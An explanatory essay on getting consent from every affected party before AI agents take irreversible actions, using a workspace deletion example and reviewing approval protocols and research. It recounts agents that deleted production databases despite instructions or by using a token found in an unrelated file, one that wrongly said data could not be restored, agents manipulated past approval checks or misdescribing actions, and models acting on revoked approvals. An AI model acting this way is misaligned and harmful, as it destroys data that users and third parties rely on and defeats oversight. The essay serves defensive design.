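The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look because the test counts a leak when a reply contains a protected string, and the checker blocks replies containing the same strings. A model could still reveal a salary by describing it in other words. The instruction scores have a similar problem, because the system can revise its replies using the same kind of automatic checks that grade them.

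The gain in helpfulness is more convincing. Separating the conversations let the models answer legitimate users they had previously refused. With DeepSeek, the system used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) but took slightly less time because the workers ran in parallel.

Harness-MU is given its list of authorised people in advance, so it shows how to enforce such a list but not how to write one. Fan and colleagues also leave actions with outside effects, such as database updates, to future work. In Ana's workspace, the system could reliably enforce "Ben must agree" once somebody had entered that rule.

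### What a prompt could have prevented

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds apps from written instructions, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but when the model did not follow that instruction, no separate check held the deletion for his approval.

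Any prompt would have gone to Lemkin, who knew what the database was for and would almost certainly have refused. He could also have worked out that the records described other people, since they covered business executives and companies. The agent also misjudged reversibility. It told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

The second case harmed more people outside the conversation. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it hit a problem with a password. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the agent then took nine seconds to delete the live database and its attached backups, with one API call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

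In an unrelated file, the agent had found an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that the company hadn't realised how much access the token gave, but cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data and added a delay before deletions.

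A prompt would probably have gone to the developer using Cursor. If it had shown only the identifier of a storage volume, a developer who thought the agent was working on a test copy might have approved the action. A better prompt would have read "This volume holds the live database and its backups". The developer would then have known that rental companies were at risk, because some of them can't operate without PocketOS. But neither those companies nor the drivers whose bookings were in the database would have had a say.

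In both cases, a clear question to the user would probably have been enough, because the user didn't want the deletion either. Ana does want hers, so a prompt that mentions only her interests wouldn't protect Ben.

### Who should identify the other parties

A tool's developer knows the tool's general effects. The storage company's developers can mark `close_workspace` as permanent, much as a developer labels actions for ActionGuard, but they can't know in advance which workspace someone will close or who will have files in it.

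The storage company holds the ownership records, so it can look up the particular workspace and find Ben. It should therefore start the list as well as make the final check. But its records won't show that Ana promised a colleague a copy, and they may not connect Carla with the files about her.

A model can fill some of these gaps by reading files and emails. Ana's agent could see Carla's name in the folder called "Client records" and find an email in which Carla asked Ana to keep everything. Reading files intrudes on people's privacy, so the agent should look at folder names first and open files only if it needs to. It will also find people with no claim, such as the stranger in a photograph.

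The model should therefore be able to add people to the list for someone to check, but never remove people the service has already listed. Some models readily acted on false approvals in the earlier trials. If such a model could also take Ben off the list, the same mistake would lead to a deletion.

When services build on one another, each company may know only some of the people an action would affect. Railway could identify PocketOS as its customer, PocketOS could identify the rental companies, and each rental company could identify its drivers. Railway could hold the deletion and ask PocketOS first, but it would have to rely on PocketOS to find out who else was at risk.

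## Reaching the right person in another organisation

Once a company knows who else an action would affect, it still has to get an answer from them. The Model Context Protocol ties each question to the user who made the call, so the storage company has to reach Ben some other way. If he is entitled to a say, the company must:

1. find him, using an address or account that really is his
2. authenticate him, so that nobody else can answer in his name
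3. show him a truthful request, including which of his files would disappear
4. keep private what the others don't need to know, such as Ana's reasons for closing the workspace
5. get his answer back in a form it can verify before it deletes anything.

### Asking Ben on his own phone

Some services already ask people for approval on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard for this, known as CIBA. It builds on OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one service with an account from another. In one example, a bank teller needs to authenticate a customer at the counter. The request starts on the teller's computer, and the customer answers on a phone.

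In the workspace case, the storage company would start the request, and the company that manages Ben's login would deliver it. Without the fields that identify the storage company, the request might contain:

```
scope=openid
login_hint=ben@example.com
binding_message=K7Q2
requested_expiry=259200
```

The exchange then has four steps:

1. The storage company proves its own identity to the login provider and sends the request. It must include exactly one hint about who Ben is, such as his email address, his phone number or a token from an earlier login.
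2. The provider immediately returns an identifier for the request, so the storage company doesn't have to keep a connection open.
3. The provider contacts Ben's phone. He proves who he is, for example with a fingerprint, and agrees or refuses.
4. The storage company gets the result in the way it chose when it registered. It can keep checking with the provider ("poll"), wait for a notice and then collect the result ("ping"), or have the provider send the result directly ("push").

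Ben's answer never passes through Ana's client, so her client can't forge it. The storage company should keep the request's identifier with the proposed closure so it knows which question he answered. The company has also asked for a time limit of three days (259,200 seconds), but the provider can set a different one.

CIBA is weaker at showing Ben what he is approving. The binding message is a short text meant to appear on both devices, so that a shopper can check that the request on their phone matches the one on the payment terminal. Ben has no second screen to check against, so "K7Q2" would mean nothing to him. The storage company could send him a separate notice that lists his 90 files and includes the same code.

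A provider can also require a user code, a secret that the user supplies before anyone can send a request to their phone. This helps stop strangers from flooding people with prompts, but Ben can't supply the code for a request he doesn't know about. His provider would need another way to limit unwanted requests, such as restricting which companies can send them.

### Letting Ben set terms in advance

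Ben might prefer not to answer every request himself. User-Managed Access (UMA) lets him set terms for other people's requests and leave an authorization server, a program that issues permissions, to apply them. Suppose he decides that Ana may read his files but nobody may delete them without asking him. If the storage company supported UMA, a deletion would work like this:

1. Ana's agent asks to delete the files. The storage company sees that it has no permission, so it registers the attempt with Ben's authorization server and gives the agent a ticket.
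2. The agent takes the ticket to that server, which checks the request against Ben's terms and may ask for proof of who is making it.
3. Because the terms call for Ben's own decision, the server tells the agent that the request is pending and asks him.
4. If he agrees, the agent collects a token and presents it to the storage company, which can then delete the files.

UMA solves the problem of finding Ben because the files lead to his authorization server. It also provides a standard place outside Ana's agent to record his objection, and the server can apply his terms without showing them to her. But Ben must register his files and write the terms beforehand, which few people would do for a workspace they have nearly forgotten. UMA also assumes that each resource has one owner, so the report that Ana and Ben wrote together would need another rule.

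*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes UMA as a standard for who may access which resource, and says it can't show whether someone kept their promises after getting permission. If Ben let Ana copy a file for private use, UMA could control her access to the file, but it wouldn't stop her from publishing the copy.

### When Ana's agent hires another agent

Suppose Ana's agent gives the job of closing the workspace to an agent run by an archiving contractor. The two could communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents that may come from different companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the calling agent sees a description of the other agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plans. This protects the contractor's methods, but Ana's side has to rely on the contractor's account of what is about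 to happen.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two states in which a task waits for the caller. "Input required" means that the agent needs more information. For example, a travel agent might ask which cities the user wants to fly between, and the caller replies with a message that carries the task's identifier. "Auth required" means that the agent needs authorization, which could be a login token or a human's approval of a destructive action. Before the purge, the contractor's agent might return the following, shown without some of its identifiers:

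```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "archive-71",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{
          "text": "Approve permanent deletion of 212 files, 90 of them Ben's?"
        }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The question goes back to whoever gave the agent the job, so by default it reaches Ana's side and not Ben's. The protocol leaves several ways to answer it:

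| What happens to the request | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The contractor's agent messages a person directly | Whoever it contacts, perhaps one of the contractor's employees |
| Ana's agent shows her the request | Ana |
| Ana's agent contacts Ben | Ben |
| Ana's agent is working for another agent and passes the request up to it | Whoever that agent asks |
| Ana's agent supplies an access token it already holds | No person |

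MuleSoft documents a gateway (a program that screens requests to an agent) that returns "auth required" when a second access token is missing. The calling agent can supply the token itself, so a person may never see the request for it. This may not be clear from the log, because A2A gives every message from the calling side the role "user", even when software wrote it.

Passing a request along can also change its meaning. Ana's agent could shorten the contractor's question to "Finish archiving?", and Ana wouldn't learn that Ben's files could be deleted. A2A normally requires an agent to explain what authorization it needs, but it doesn't require other agents to pass on the original wording. It would be safer for the storage company to sign the description of the deletion, so that Ana's client or Ben's could check that nobody had altered it.

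The protocol gives more protection to credentials, its term for whatever represents the approval. They normally go straight to the agent that asked, outside the conversation, so the agents in between can't read or reuse them. The agent that asked can then continue without waiting for another message. If Ben approved directly, the contractor's agent could start the purge before Ana's agent detected that he had answered, unless Ana's agent had subscribed to updates or kept checking the task.

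The A2A specification also deliberately doesn't define what an approval permits, how long the permission lasts or how to revoke it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. If Ben replied "Fine by me", he might mean his 90 files while the contractor's agent took him to mean all 212. The *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), written about an early version, recommended fields for explicit user consent. It also recommended sending sensitive data directly to the party that needs it, which would keep Ben's file list away from agents that only relay the request.

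### Agents that answer to different people

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) argues that the Model Context Protocol and A2A both assume one principal, who owns and trusts every agent involved. That claim is too strong for A2A, which is designed to work across companies and lets a calling agent contact other people. But authority in A2A still traces back to whoever started the task, so Ben can take part only if somebody along that chain decides to involve him.

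In the MPAC protocol, agents that work for different principals join a shared session run by a program called the coordinator. They announce their plans before they act, and in the stricter of two modes they also need the coordinator's authorization. Suppose Ben's agent had announced that it was working on his 90 files, and Ana's agent then announced that it would delete the workspace. The coordinator would detect the overlap and report a conflict, which each agent could accept or dispute.

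Only an owner or an appointed arbiter may settle the conflict. If someone escalates it, the arbiter or the person they escalated it to decides. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator rejects further changes to the disputed files, which is a sensible default before a permanent deletion.

However, the coordinator detects conflicts by comparing announced plans. If Ben wanted to keep his files but wasn't using them, his agent might not have announced any plan, so the coordinator would find no conflict. To protect them, his agent would have to announce "keep these files" as a plan and keep renewing it. The announcements would also show Ana's plans to everyone in the session, even if she had good reason to keep them private.

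Qian and colleagues built two versions of the software and ran 223 tests on them. In 66 of these, they tried to break the rules, for example by having an agent appoint itself as arbiter. In one live demonstration with Claude, agents for a security engineer and a code-quality engineer planned to edit the same files and agreed that the security fix should go first. In another, two agents disagreed and a third instance of Claude decided between them. Language models stood in for the people in these disputes, so the results show that agents can use the protocol to reach a decision, but not that anyone affected would have consented to it.

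The researchers also report that three agents reviewed a code change in 27 seconds with MPAC, compared with 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and the slower setup made the agents work one after another, so much of the gain probably came from working at the same time. More importantly for Ben, Qian and colleagues say that verifying signatures and establishing trust across organisations remain gaps. The storage company would need both to accept a decision from his agent.

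Anumati deals with the narrower problem of how an agent accepts a service's terms for its user. Kadaboina had previously built a system that recorded exactly which terms people accepted, and found that they spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen. Anumati requires an agent to go through the terms clause by clause and record whether it understands each one and whether it disputes it. The service blocks any function covered by a disputed clause but can leave the others available. Before each action, the agent also records the relevant clause, its decision and its reasons.

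The storage company could publish a clause requiring every owner to approve the deletion of a shared workspace. Ana's agent would then have to address that clause before the purge, and the record would show whether the agent had considered Ben. But the agent writes the record itself, and Kadaboina acknowledges that a malicious agent could claim to understand a prohibition and then violate it. Anumati's optional mode, in which the service makes the decision before each action, would suit a permanent deletion better.

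Kadaboina used an automatic checker to test nine rules, including that an agent can't act without a consent record. All nine held, but the checker covered only a limited number of changes to the terms and to the agent. In a demonstration, software stopped a marketing agent from combining customer data for "behavioural profiling" but allowed "statistical analysis". The agent declared these purposes itself, so a dishonest agent could have passed the check by declaring "statistical analysis" while doing profiling. Checking the records took less than a millisecond, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

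### Making sure that Ben answered

If the storage company emails Ben a link, his own agent might open it before he does. An agent that can read his email and use his browser might be able to reset his password, log in and approve the deletion. It might do this because it misunderstood its instructions or because an attacker had planted new ones.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can manipulate agents built on several recent models into getting around approval checks, including checks that rely on an emailed code. The paper defines a stricter standard, inalienable human-in-the-loop (I-HITL), with two requirements. The service must accept an approval that an honest person gives, and nobody can make it accept one that the person didn't give. The second requirement must hold even if an agent has taken complete control of the person's computer.

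The researchers prove that this is impossible if Ben can reach the service only through that computer. Anything he types, including a password, passes through the agent, which could send the same thing without him. He therefore needs something trustworthy that the agent can't control, such as a separate device. The device must also prove that it created its own signing key. Otherwise, an agent could register its own key and pretend it belonged to Ben's phone. Common authenticator apps and hardware wallets (small devices that store cryptocurrency keys) generally don't meet these requirements.

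Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign to show that the standard can be met. The person approves through an Android or iPhone app, or a Ledger hardware wallet, by pressing a button or passing a biometric check such as a fingerprint. The researchers assume that agents can't physically operate the device.

A strong version of I-HITL also prevents people from letting an agent approve things for them. Ben might reasonably want his agent to handle routine requests, so a storage company shouldn't use the strong version for everything. It makes more sense when the company is about to delete the only copies of his recordings, because a general instruction he gave his agent last year wouldn't show that he agreed to lose them.

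I-HITL can't ensure that Ben thinks about his answer, since a person who approves prompts without reading them can do the same on a second device. It also assumes that the service is honest, so Ben would still have to trust the storage company to describe the deletion correctly and to delete only the files it listed.

### Carla may have no account at all

No single design takes the storage company through all five steps, even for Ben:

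| Design | Finds Ben | Authenticates him | Shows what he would lose | Protects privacy | Returns a verifiable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | No, the company must supply a hint | Yes | Only in a short message | Partly, but his login provider learns of the request | Yes |
| UMA | Yes, if he registered his files | Yes | Depends on the authorization server | Yes, Ana need not see his terms | Yes |
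| A2A | No | No | In text that agents can reword | Partly, by keeping credentials out of the conversation | Only if both sides agree on a format |
| MPAC | Only if his agent joins | Identifies his agent | Shows his agent which files overlap | No, agents announce their plans | Not yet across organisations |
| Anumati | No | No | No | Not its purpose | Only a record from Ana's agent |
| Countersign | No | Yes, once he registers a device | Yes, if the company describes it correctly | Not its purpose | Yes |

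The storage company can ask Ben for approval without an agent-to-agent protocol. It can find him in its ownership records, show him the list of files on its own website and send the final question to his phone through CIBA. For files he can't replace, it could ask for approval on a Countersign device instead. The company could build most of this today, although I-HITL is still a prototype and Ben would have to set up his device beforehand.

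Carla is much harder to reach because she may have no account, agent or registered device. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. The framework divides systems of agents into three tiers, which help explain the difference. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can impose an approval rule on all of them. In the second, several organisations accept shared rules, but each controls only its own part. In the third, agents meet in open environments with no central authority.

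Ana and Ben are closest to the second tier, because both accepted the storage company's terms and the company can enforce a rule about co-owners. Carla never accepted those terms, so she is closer to the third. The framework covers little else about her situation, because it concentrates on interactions between agents and she doesn't have an agent. But Reid and colleagues conclude that controls in open environments depend increasingly on shared frameworks and public infrastructure. For Carla, that might mean a government digital identity that lets her prove who she is without opening an account with the storage company.

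Until something like that is widely available, Ana and Ben should probably contact her themselves, because they know her and have whatever contact details she gave them. The storage company could provide a link to a page where she can respond without an account. The first message should reveal as little as possible, because a new employee may now read her old work email. "We are closing an old project and would like to check something with you" is safer than a description of her records.

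The page then has to verify that the person responding is Carla. A response through a link sent to her address shows only that someone, or someone's agent, can read her mail. The company could ask for a copy of her passport, but that might be more sensitive than the records she is trying to protect. In the I-HITL model, the trusted channel can also be a place where people deal with each other in person, such as a bank branch. Carla could similarly visit Ana's office, or Ana could call a number she already had for Carla.

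The amount of proof the company requires should depend on what Carla asks for. If someone pretending to be Carla asks Ana and Ben to keep the records, the company mainly has to store more data and delete it later. If an impostor agrees to the purge, Carla could lose evidence she needs in court. A reply from her usual email address may therefore be enough to postpone the deletion, but the company should want stronger proof before it treats her as having agreed to it.

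## Can several approvals stay valid until the action happens?

Suppose the storage company does ask both owners. Ana approves the closure on Monday, Ben approves it on Thursday, and the purge runs on Friday night. Since Ana approved, Ben may have added a file she has never seen, or she may have changed her mind. Both approvals were valid when they were given, but the company needs both to be valid just before it deletes the files.

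*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for cases where an approved call has a different effect by the time it runs. For example, a query that selects database rows to delete may find more rows on Friday than on Monday. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives a case in which the call stays the same but a fact behind the approval changes. Someone approves paying an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor.

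GitHub gives programmers a partial remedy by letting projects automatically discard old approvals, so that reviewers have to look again. Since 2023, this has included approvals given before a change to the version of the project that the new code builds on, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

### The odds of getting every answer

The more people who must agree, the less likely it is that they all answer in time. Suppose five people are asked, and each has a 90% chance of saying yes before the deadline, independently of the others:

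```
all five say yes         0.9^5                = 0.590
exactly four say yes     5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1      = 0.328
exactly three say yes    10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2   = 0.073
at least three say yes                        = 0.991
```

Requiring unanimity succeeds 59% of the time, and requiring a quorum of three succeeds 99% of the time. If each approval also has a 5% chance of lapsing before the action happens, these rates fall to 46% and 98%.

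The quorum does so well partly because three approvers can override two refusals. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule that counts refusals separately. A request fails if anyone with a veto refuses or if refusals reach a set number. Otherwise, it passes if it has enough approvals and goes to someone else for a decision if it doesn't. For example, if a request needs three approvals and fails at two refusals, it passes when three people approve and two don't respond, but fails if those two refuse.

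Slow objectors have a say only if the action waits for them. If it runs as soon as the third approval arrives, two people who would have refused an hour later have no influence. Waiting until a fixed closing time solves this but delays every request. In AWS's Multi-party approval, a session lasts 24 hours. AWS doesn't email approvers the result, so an approver who doesn't check the website might not find out that the operation went ahead.

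### What databases do

Databases face a similar problem when one transaction changes records on several computers. If a transfer takes $100 from an account on one computer and adds it to an account on another, both changes must happen or neither. The classic solution is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe in detail. In simplified form:

1. A coordinator asks every participating computer to prepare.
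2. Each computer that can do its part saves what it needs and votes yes. Any computer that can't do its part aborts.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator tells them all to commit. If a vote is missing for too long, it tells them all to abort.

A computer can withdraw for any reason before it votes yes. After that it can't decide alone, because another computer may already have committed based on its vote. If the coordinator fails once all the votes are in, the computers can't tell whether it decided to commit or abort, so they have to wait until someone repairs it. Gray and Lamport solve this by using several coordinators. With three, the transaction can still finish if one fails.

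This design suits consent well in that nothing happens until everyone has agreed, and a missing answer stops the transaction. But a yes from a computer commits it to going ahead if the others agree, and it can lock its own records to make sure it does. Ben may agree on Thursday and change his mind by Friday. If the company treated his yes as binding, he would be stuck like the waiting computer, unable to stop the loss of his own files. Extra coordinators wouldn't help him, because no machine has failed.

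Computers also usually vote within a fraction of a second, while Ben may need three weeks. It therefore makes sense to let people withdraw for as long as the request is open, and to use all-or-nothing methods only at the end, when machines carry out the decision.

### Tying an approval to what will happen

Nobody can check whether an approval is still valid without knowing exactly what it covers. Many coding agents write the description on their own approval screens, so an agent under an attacker's control could describe one action and run another. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets out four requirements to prevent this:

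- A trusted program, rather than the agent, describes the action, and bases the description on the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as permanent deletion.
- The agent can't alter the screen or answer for the person.
- Only the action on the screen can run.

To meet the last requirement, the program computes a fingerprint of the action and refuses to run any action with a different fingerprint. Weng's prototype refused all three substitutions in a small test. The prototype assumes that the screen is trustworthy and that every action passes through the program.

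Describing actions accurately was much harder. Weng ran the prototype on 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary commands, and it let 10.0% through without a prompt. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, so a person would have had to review them. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. The storage company has an easier job, because it wrote `close_workspace` and knows what it does.

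In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and its tools. The gateway stores each risky call and writes an approval card from it. The user's phone signs the call's fingerprint, and the gateway then runs the stored copy, even if the agent later sends something different. Similarly, under European payment rules, a payer's approval code is valid only for the amount and payee shown on the screen.

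In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they read the agent's description, but all refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from descriptions and 98% from cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on cards, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the rate would have been about 2%.

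When the agent lied in its description, a simulated approver that compared the screen with the task let through 54% of attacks without the card and 3% with it. The card also displayed the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and when the simulated approver believed that explanation, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the card. None of these tests involved people, so they show that a card can contain the necessary facts but not that Ben would read them.

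Kodathala and colleagues also examined the approval steps in ten toolkits for running agents. Someone could change the action after approval in four of the eight steps where the researchers could measure this. By their reading, none of the toolkits produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a call's parameters while the call waits for approval, so that they can't change. The call's effect can still change, however. If Ben had added ten files by Friday, Ana's call would delete those too.

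### Checking authority at the last moment

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization, first published in July 2026. An action may go ahead only if at least one complete justification for it is valid at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What must be true | For the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The permission is still in force | Neither owner has withdrawn |
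| Current facts | The facts behind the permission haven't changed | The workspace contains the files they saw |
| Finished dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The copy of Ana's files has finished |
| Exact match | The permission covers this action | The call closes this workspace and no other |
| Open path | Nobody has cancelled the process behind the action | Ana hasn't cancelled her agent's task |

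The service has to check that all the approvals are still valid and carry out the action in one indivisible step. If it checked two seconds before midnight and deleted the files at midnight, it would miss an approval withdrawn one second before midnight. A database can combine the check and the change in one transaction, so every withdrawal comes either before both or after both.

A single justification must also pass every check. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a ticket, a record in a support system. Approval 3 permits a change to version 7 of the ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The approver gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

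| | Is it still live? | Does it match version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A program that checked each column separately would find one live approval and one that matches the current version, and it would allow the change. Yet no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake pooling. The difference between the safe rule and the unsafe one is the order of the words:

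```
safe:    some approval passes every check
unsafe:  every check has some approval that passes it
```

Commit-time authorization prevents pooling by requiring each piece of evidence to be labeled with the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro gave computer-checked proofs that the rule then accepts an action only if it has a live approval for the current version, as long as the services that issue the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. So far, pooling has appeared only in constructed tests.

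A similar mistake is easy to make with two approvers. If Ana approves deleting 212 files on Monday, Ben adds another file on Wednesday, and he approves deleting all 213 on Thursday, then both owners have approved, but they approved different lists. The company needs one joint justification in which both approvals specify the same list of files.

### Do agents notice that an approval has lapsed?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five models worked through 18 office-style tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of its conditions changed. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority:

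| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

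Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The agents could not detect some of the changes in the first column, so those failures are weak evidence about the models. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the agents' ordinary tools, and every model still went ahead in more than half of the visible cases it handled. When the service made the final check, no unauthorized change got through, which was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

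Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. In three customer-service tasks from a well-known benchmark, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the models still made the change every time and received full marks under the official scoring.

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause a call for approval but doesn't check the facts again before it runs the call. In 23 runs where something changed during the pause, it carried out all 28 writes without valid authority. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the service refused all 28. In another test, each of the five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the second approval was out of date. LangChain still made the second change in all five runs, and the added check refused it in all five. Ana could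 have this problem if her agent deleted some duplicates and then tried to close the workspace using an approval she had given before the deletion.

Another experiment used the OpenHands coding agent, which fixed software bugs and then published the results. After the agent read its approval, the owner revoked permission to publish to the live version without telling it. Without a final check of the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the live version in all 12 runs, and their code passed every test. With the check, they published instead to a test area they had separate permission to use in 11 of 12 runs, and stopped in the other. A refusal therefore doesn't have to end the work if someone has approved a fallback in advance.

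### What the final check costs and misses

Santos-Grueiro's software took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorization check, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Needless refusals are a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 requests tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the version number had changed. In the LangChain tests, approvals also lapsed when someone edited a field that the agent had never read. An approval should therefore depend only on facts that matter to the decision, so Ben's consent should lapse if a file is added to the folder but not if the folder's colour changes.

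When one company stores the approvals and another stores the files, a single transaction can't cover both. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, which permits one exact action once and expires quickly. The company storing the files uses up the reservation as it makes the change. But until the reservation expires, it stays valid even if the approver withdraws. With a ten-second reservation, Ben could withdraw and still lose his files a few seconds later.

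The method also protects only against changes to facts that somebody listed, and only if every action passes through the check. Shu, who designed a competing method, reports that a reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's system allowed invalid actions in 44.5% of tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used different rules and a different final check.

The tasks were small and artificial, so they can't show how often real agents act on lapsed approvals. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a relevant change, such as an edit to the approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. Although 13 of the flaws came from one product, the sample suggests that checking whether an approval covers the action deserves at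 least as much attention as checking whether it is still valid.

### Reusing an earlier yes

If approvals go stale, a company may want to save people the trouble of answering again. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a system that can reuse old decisions. It keeps approvals in a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not edit. A log entry that says "Alice approved" doesn't show what she saw or which rules applied, so each ledger entry includes both. Before an irreversible action, a program called the adapter checks that:

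1. the agent's route to the action included the required approval step
2. the approver decided under the rules and records that the system fixed at the start
3. the item about to go out is the one the approver saw, including any edits they made
4. any reused or automatic decision meets the conditions for reuse.

Only the adapter has the password or key for the final action, so the agent can't skip the check. An agent that can run commands with its user's own credentials could bypass the check.

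Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions to see how many reviews the system could have skipped. The system reused a decision only when the new case exactly matched an old one. For code and translations, it could also apply a simple rule, such as allowing documentation changes.

| Type of work | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
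|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

Some of the differences were probably minor edits, and the study doesn't measure how much harm they would have caused. But people often decided differently in cases that the software could not distinguish. If Ben agreed to delete a similar workspace last year, that is weak evidence that he agrees now.

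The design has a larger gap for shared decisions, because it allows only one decision-maker for each approval step. Its four checks also don't detect whether the approver has changed their mind. The ledger would give the storage company good evidence of what Ana and Ben agreed to, but the company would need a final check that they both still agree.

### A protocol for Ana and Ben

The storage company could combine these ideas. It would start with a precise request, much like an example in lecture slides from UT Austin, in which an agent asks to publish a quiz and the request lists the exact students, times and conditions. For the workspace, it might read:

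```json
{
  "operation": "close_workspace",
  "workspace_id": "old-project",
  "list_version": 14,
  "list_sha256": "9c4...",
  "files": { "total": 212, "ben": 90 },
  "approvers": ["ana", "ben"],
  "answer_by": "2027-01-25T09:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2027-02-01T09:00:00Z",
  "preconditions": {
    "ana_copy_complete": true,
    "open_requests_to_keep_data": 0
  }
}
```

The field `list_sha256` holds a fingerprint of the file list. The request opens on 4 January and then goes through five steps:

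1. The company makes the workspace read-only, so the list can't change while people decide.
2. It asks Ana and Ben separately. Each sees the files they would lose, whether copies exist, and the deadline.
3. Either owner can press "Resume work", which unlocks the workspace and cancels the request.
4. Once both have approved list 14, the company tells them and waits 48 hours.
5. It makes the final check and commits to the purge in a single step, which also uses up both approvals. It then sends both owners a receipt.

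The read-only setting works like a database lock, except that either owner can remove it. An owner who needs to edit the files has shown that the workspace is still in use, which is a good reason to stop. The final check is:

```
purge only if
  both approvals are live and name list 14
  the files still match list 14
  the copy of Ana's files is complete
  Carla has no open request to keep her records
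  nobody has cancelled or already used this request
```

*HGC* (2026) recommends a similar last step, in which the system permanently uses up the right to send a request just before sending it. For the receipt, the company could follow *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft standard in which each approver signs the exact action with their own key. Ben could then show an outsider what he had and hadn't agreed to, even if the storage company had closed.

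**Expiry.** AWS's 24-hour limit may suit employees whose job includes answering requests, but Ben could easily be away that long. Here the owners have three weeks to answer, and every approval expires a week after that deadline. If Ben says yes on the last day, the company has five days after the 48-hour wait to deal with any technical delay. If it needs longer, it has to ask both owners again.

Either owner can withdraw approval with one click, without giving a reason, until the final step begins. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that does not act when its record of withdrawals is too old. The storage company should do the same, so that a broken connection postpones the purge rather than letting it go ahead after Ben has changed his mind.

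Ben might give only partial approval, agreeing to lose 60 files but not his 30 recordings. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats such an answer as a duty to carry out the approved part and a duty to protect the rest. The company should write a new list without the recordings and ask Ana to approve it, since she may not want to keep paying for a partly open workspace.

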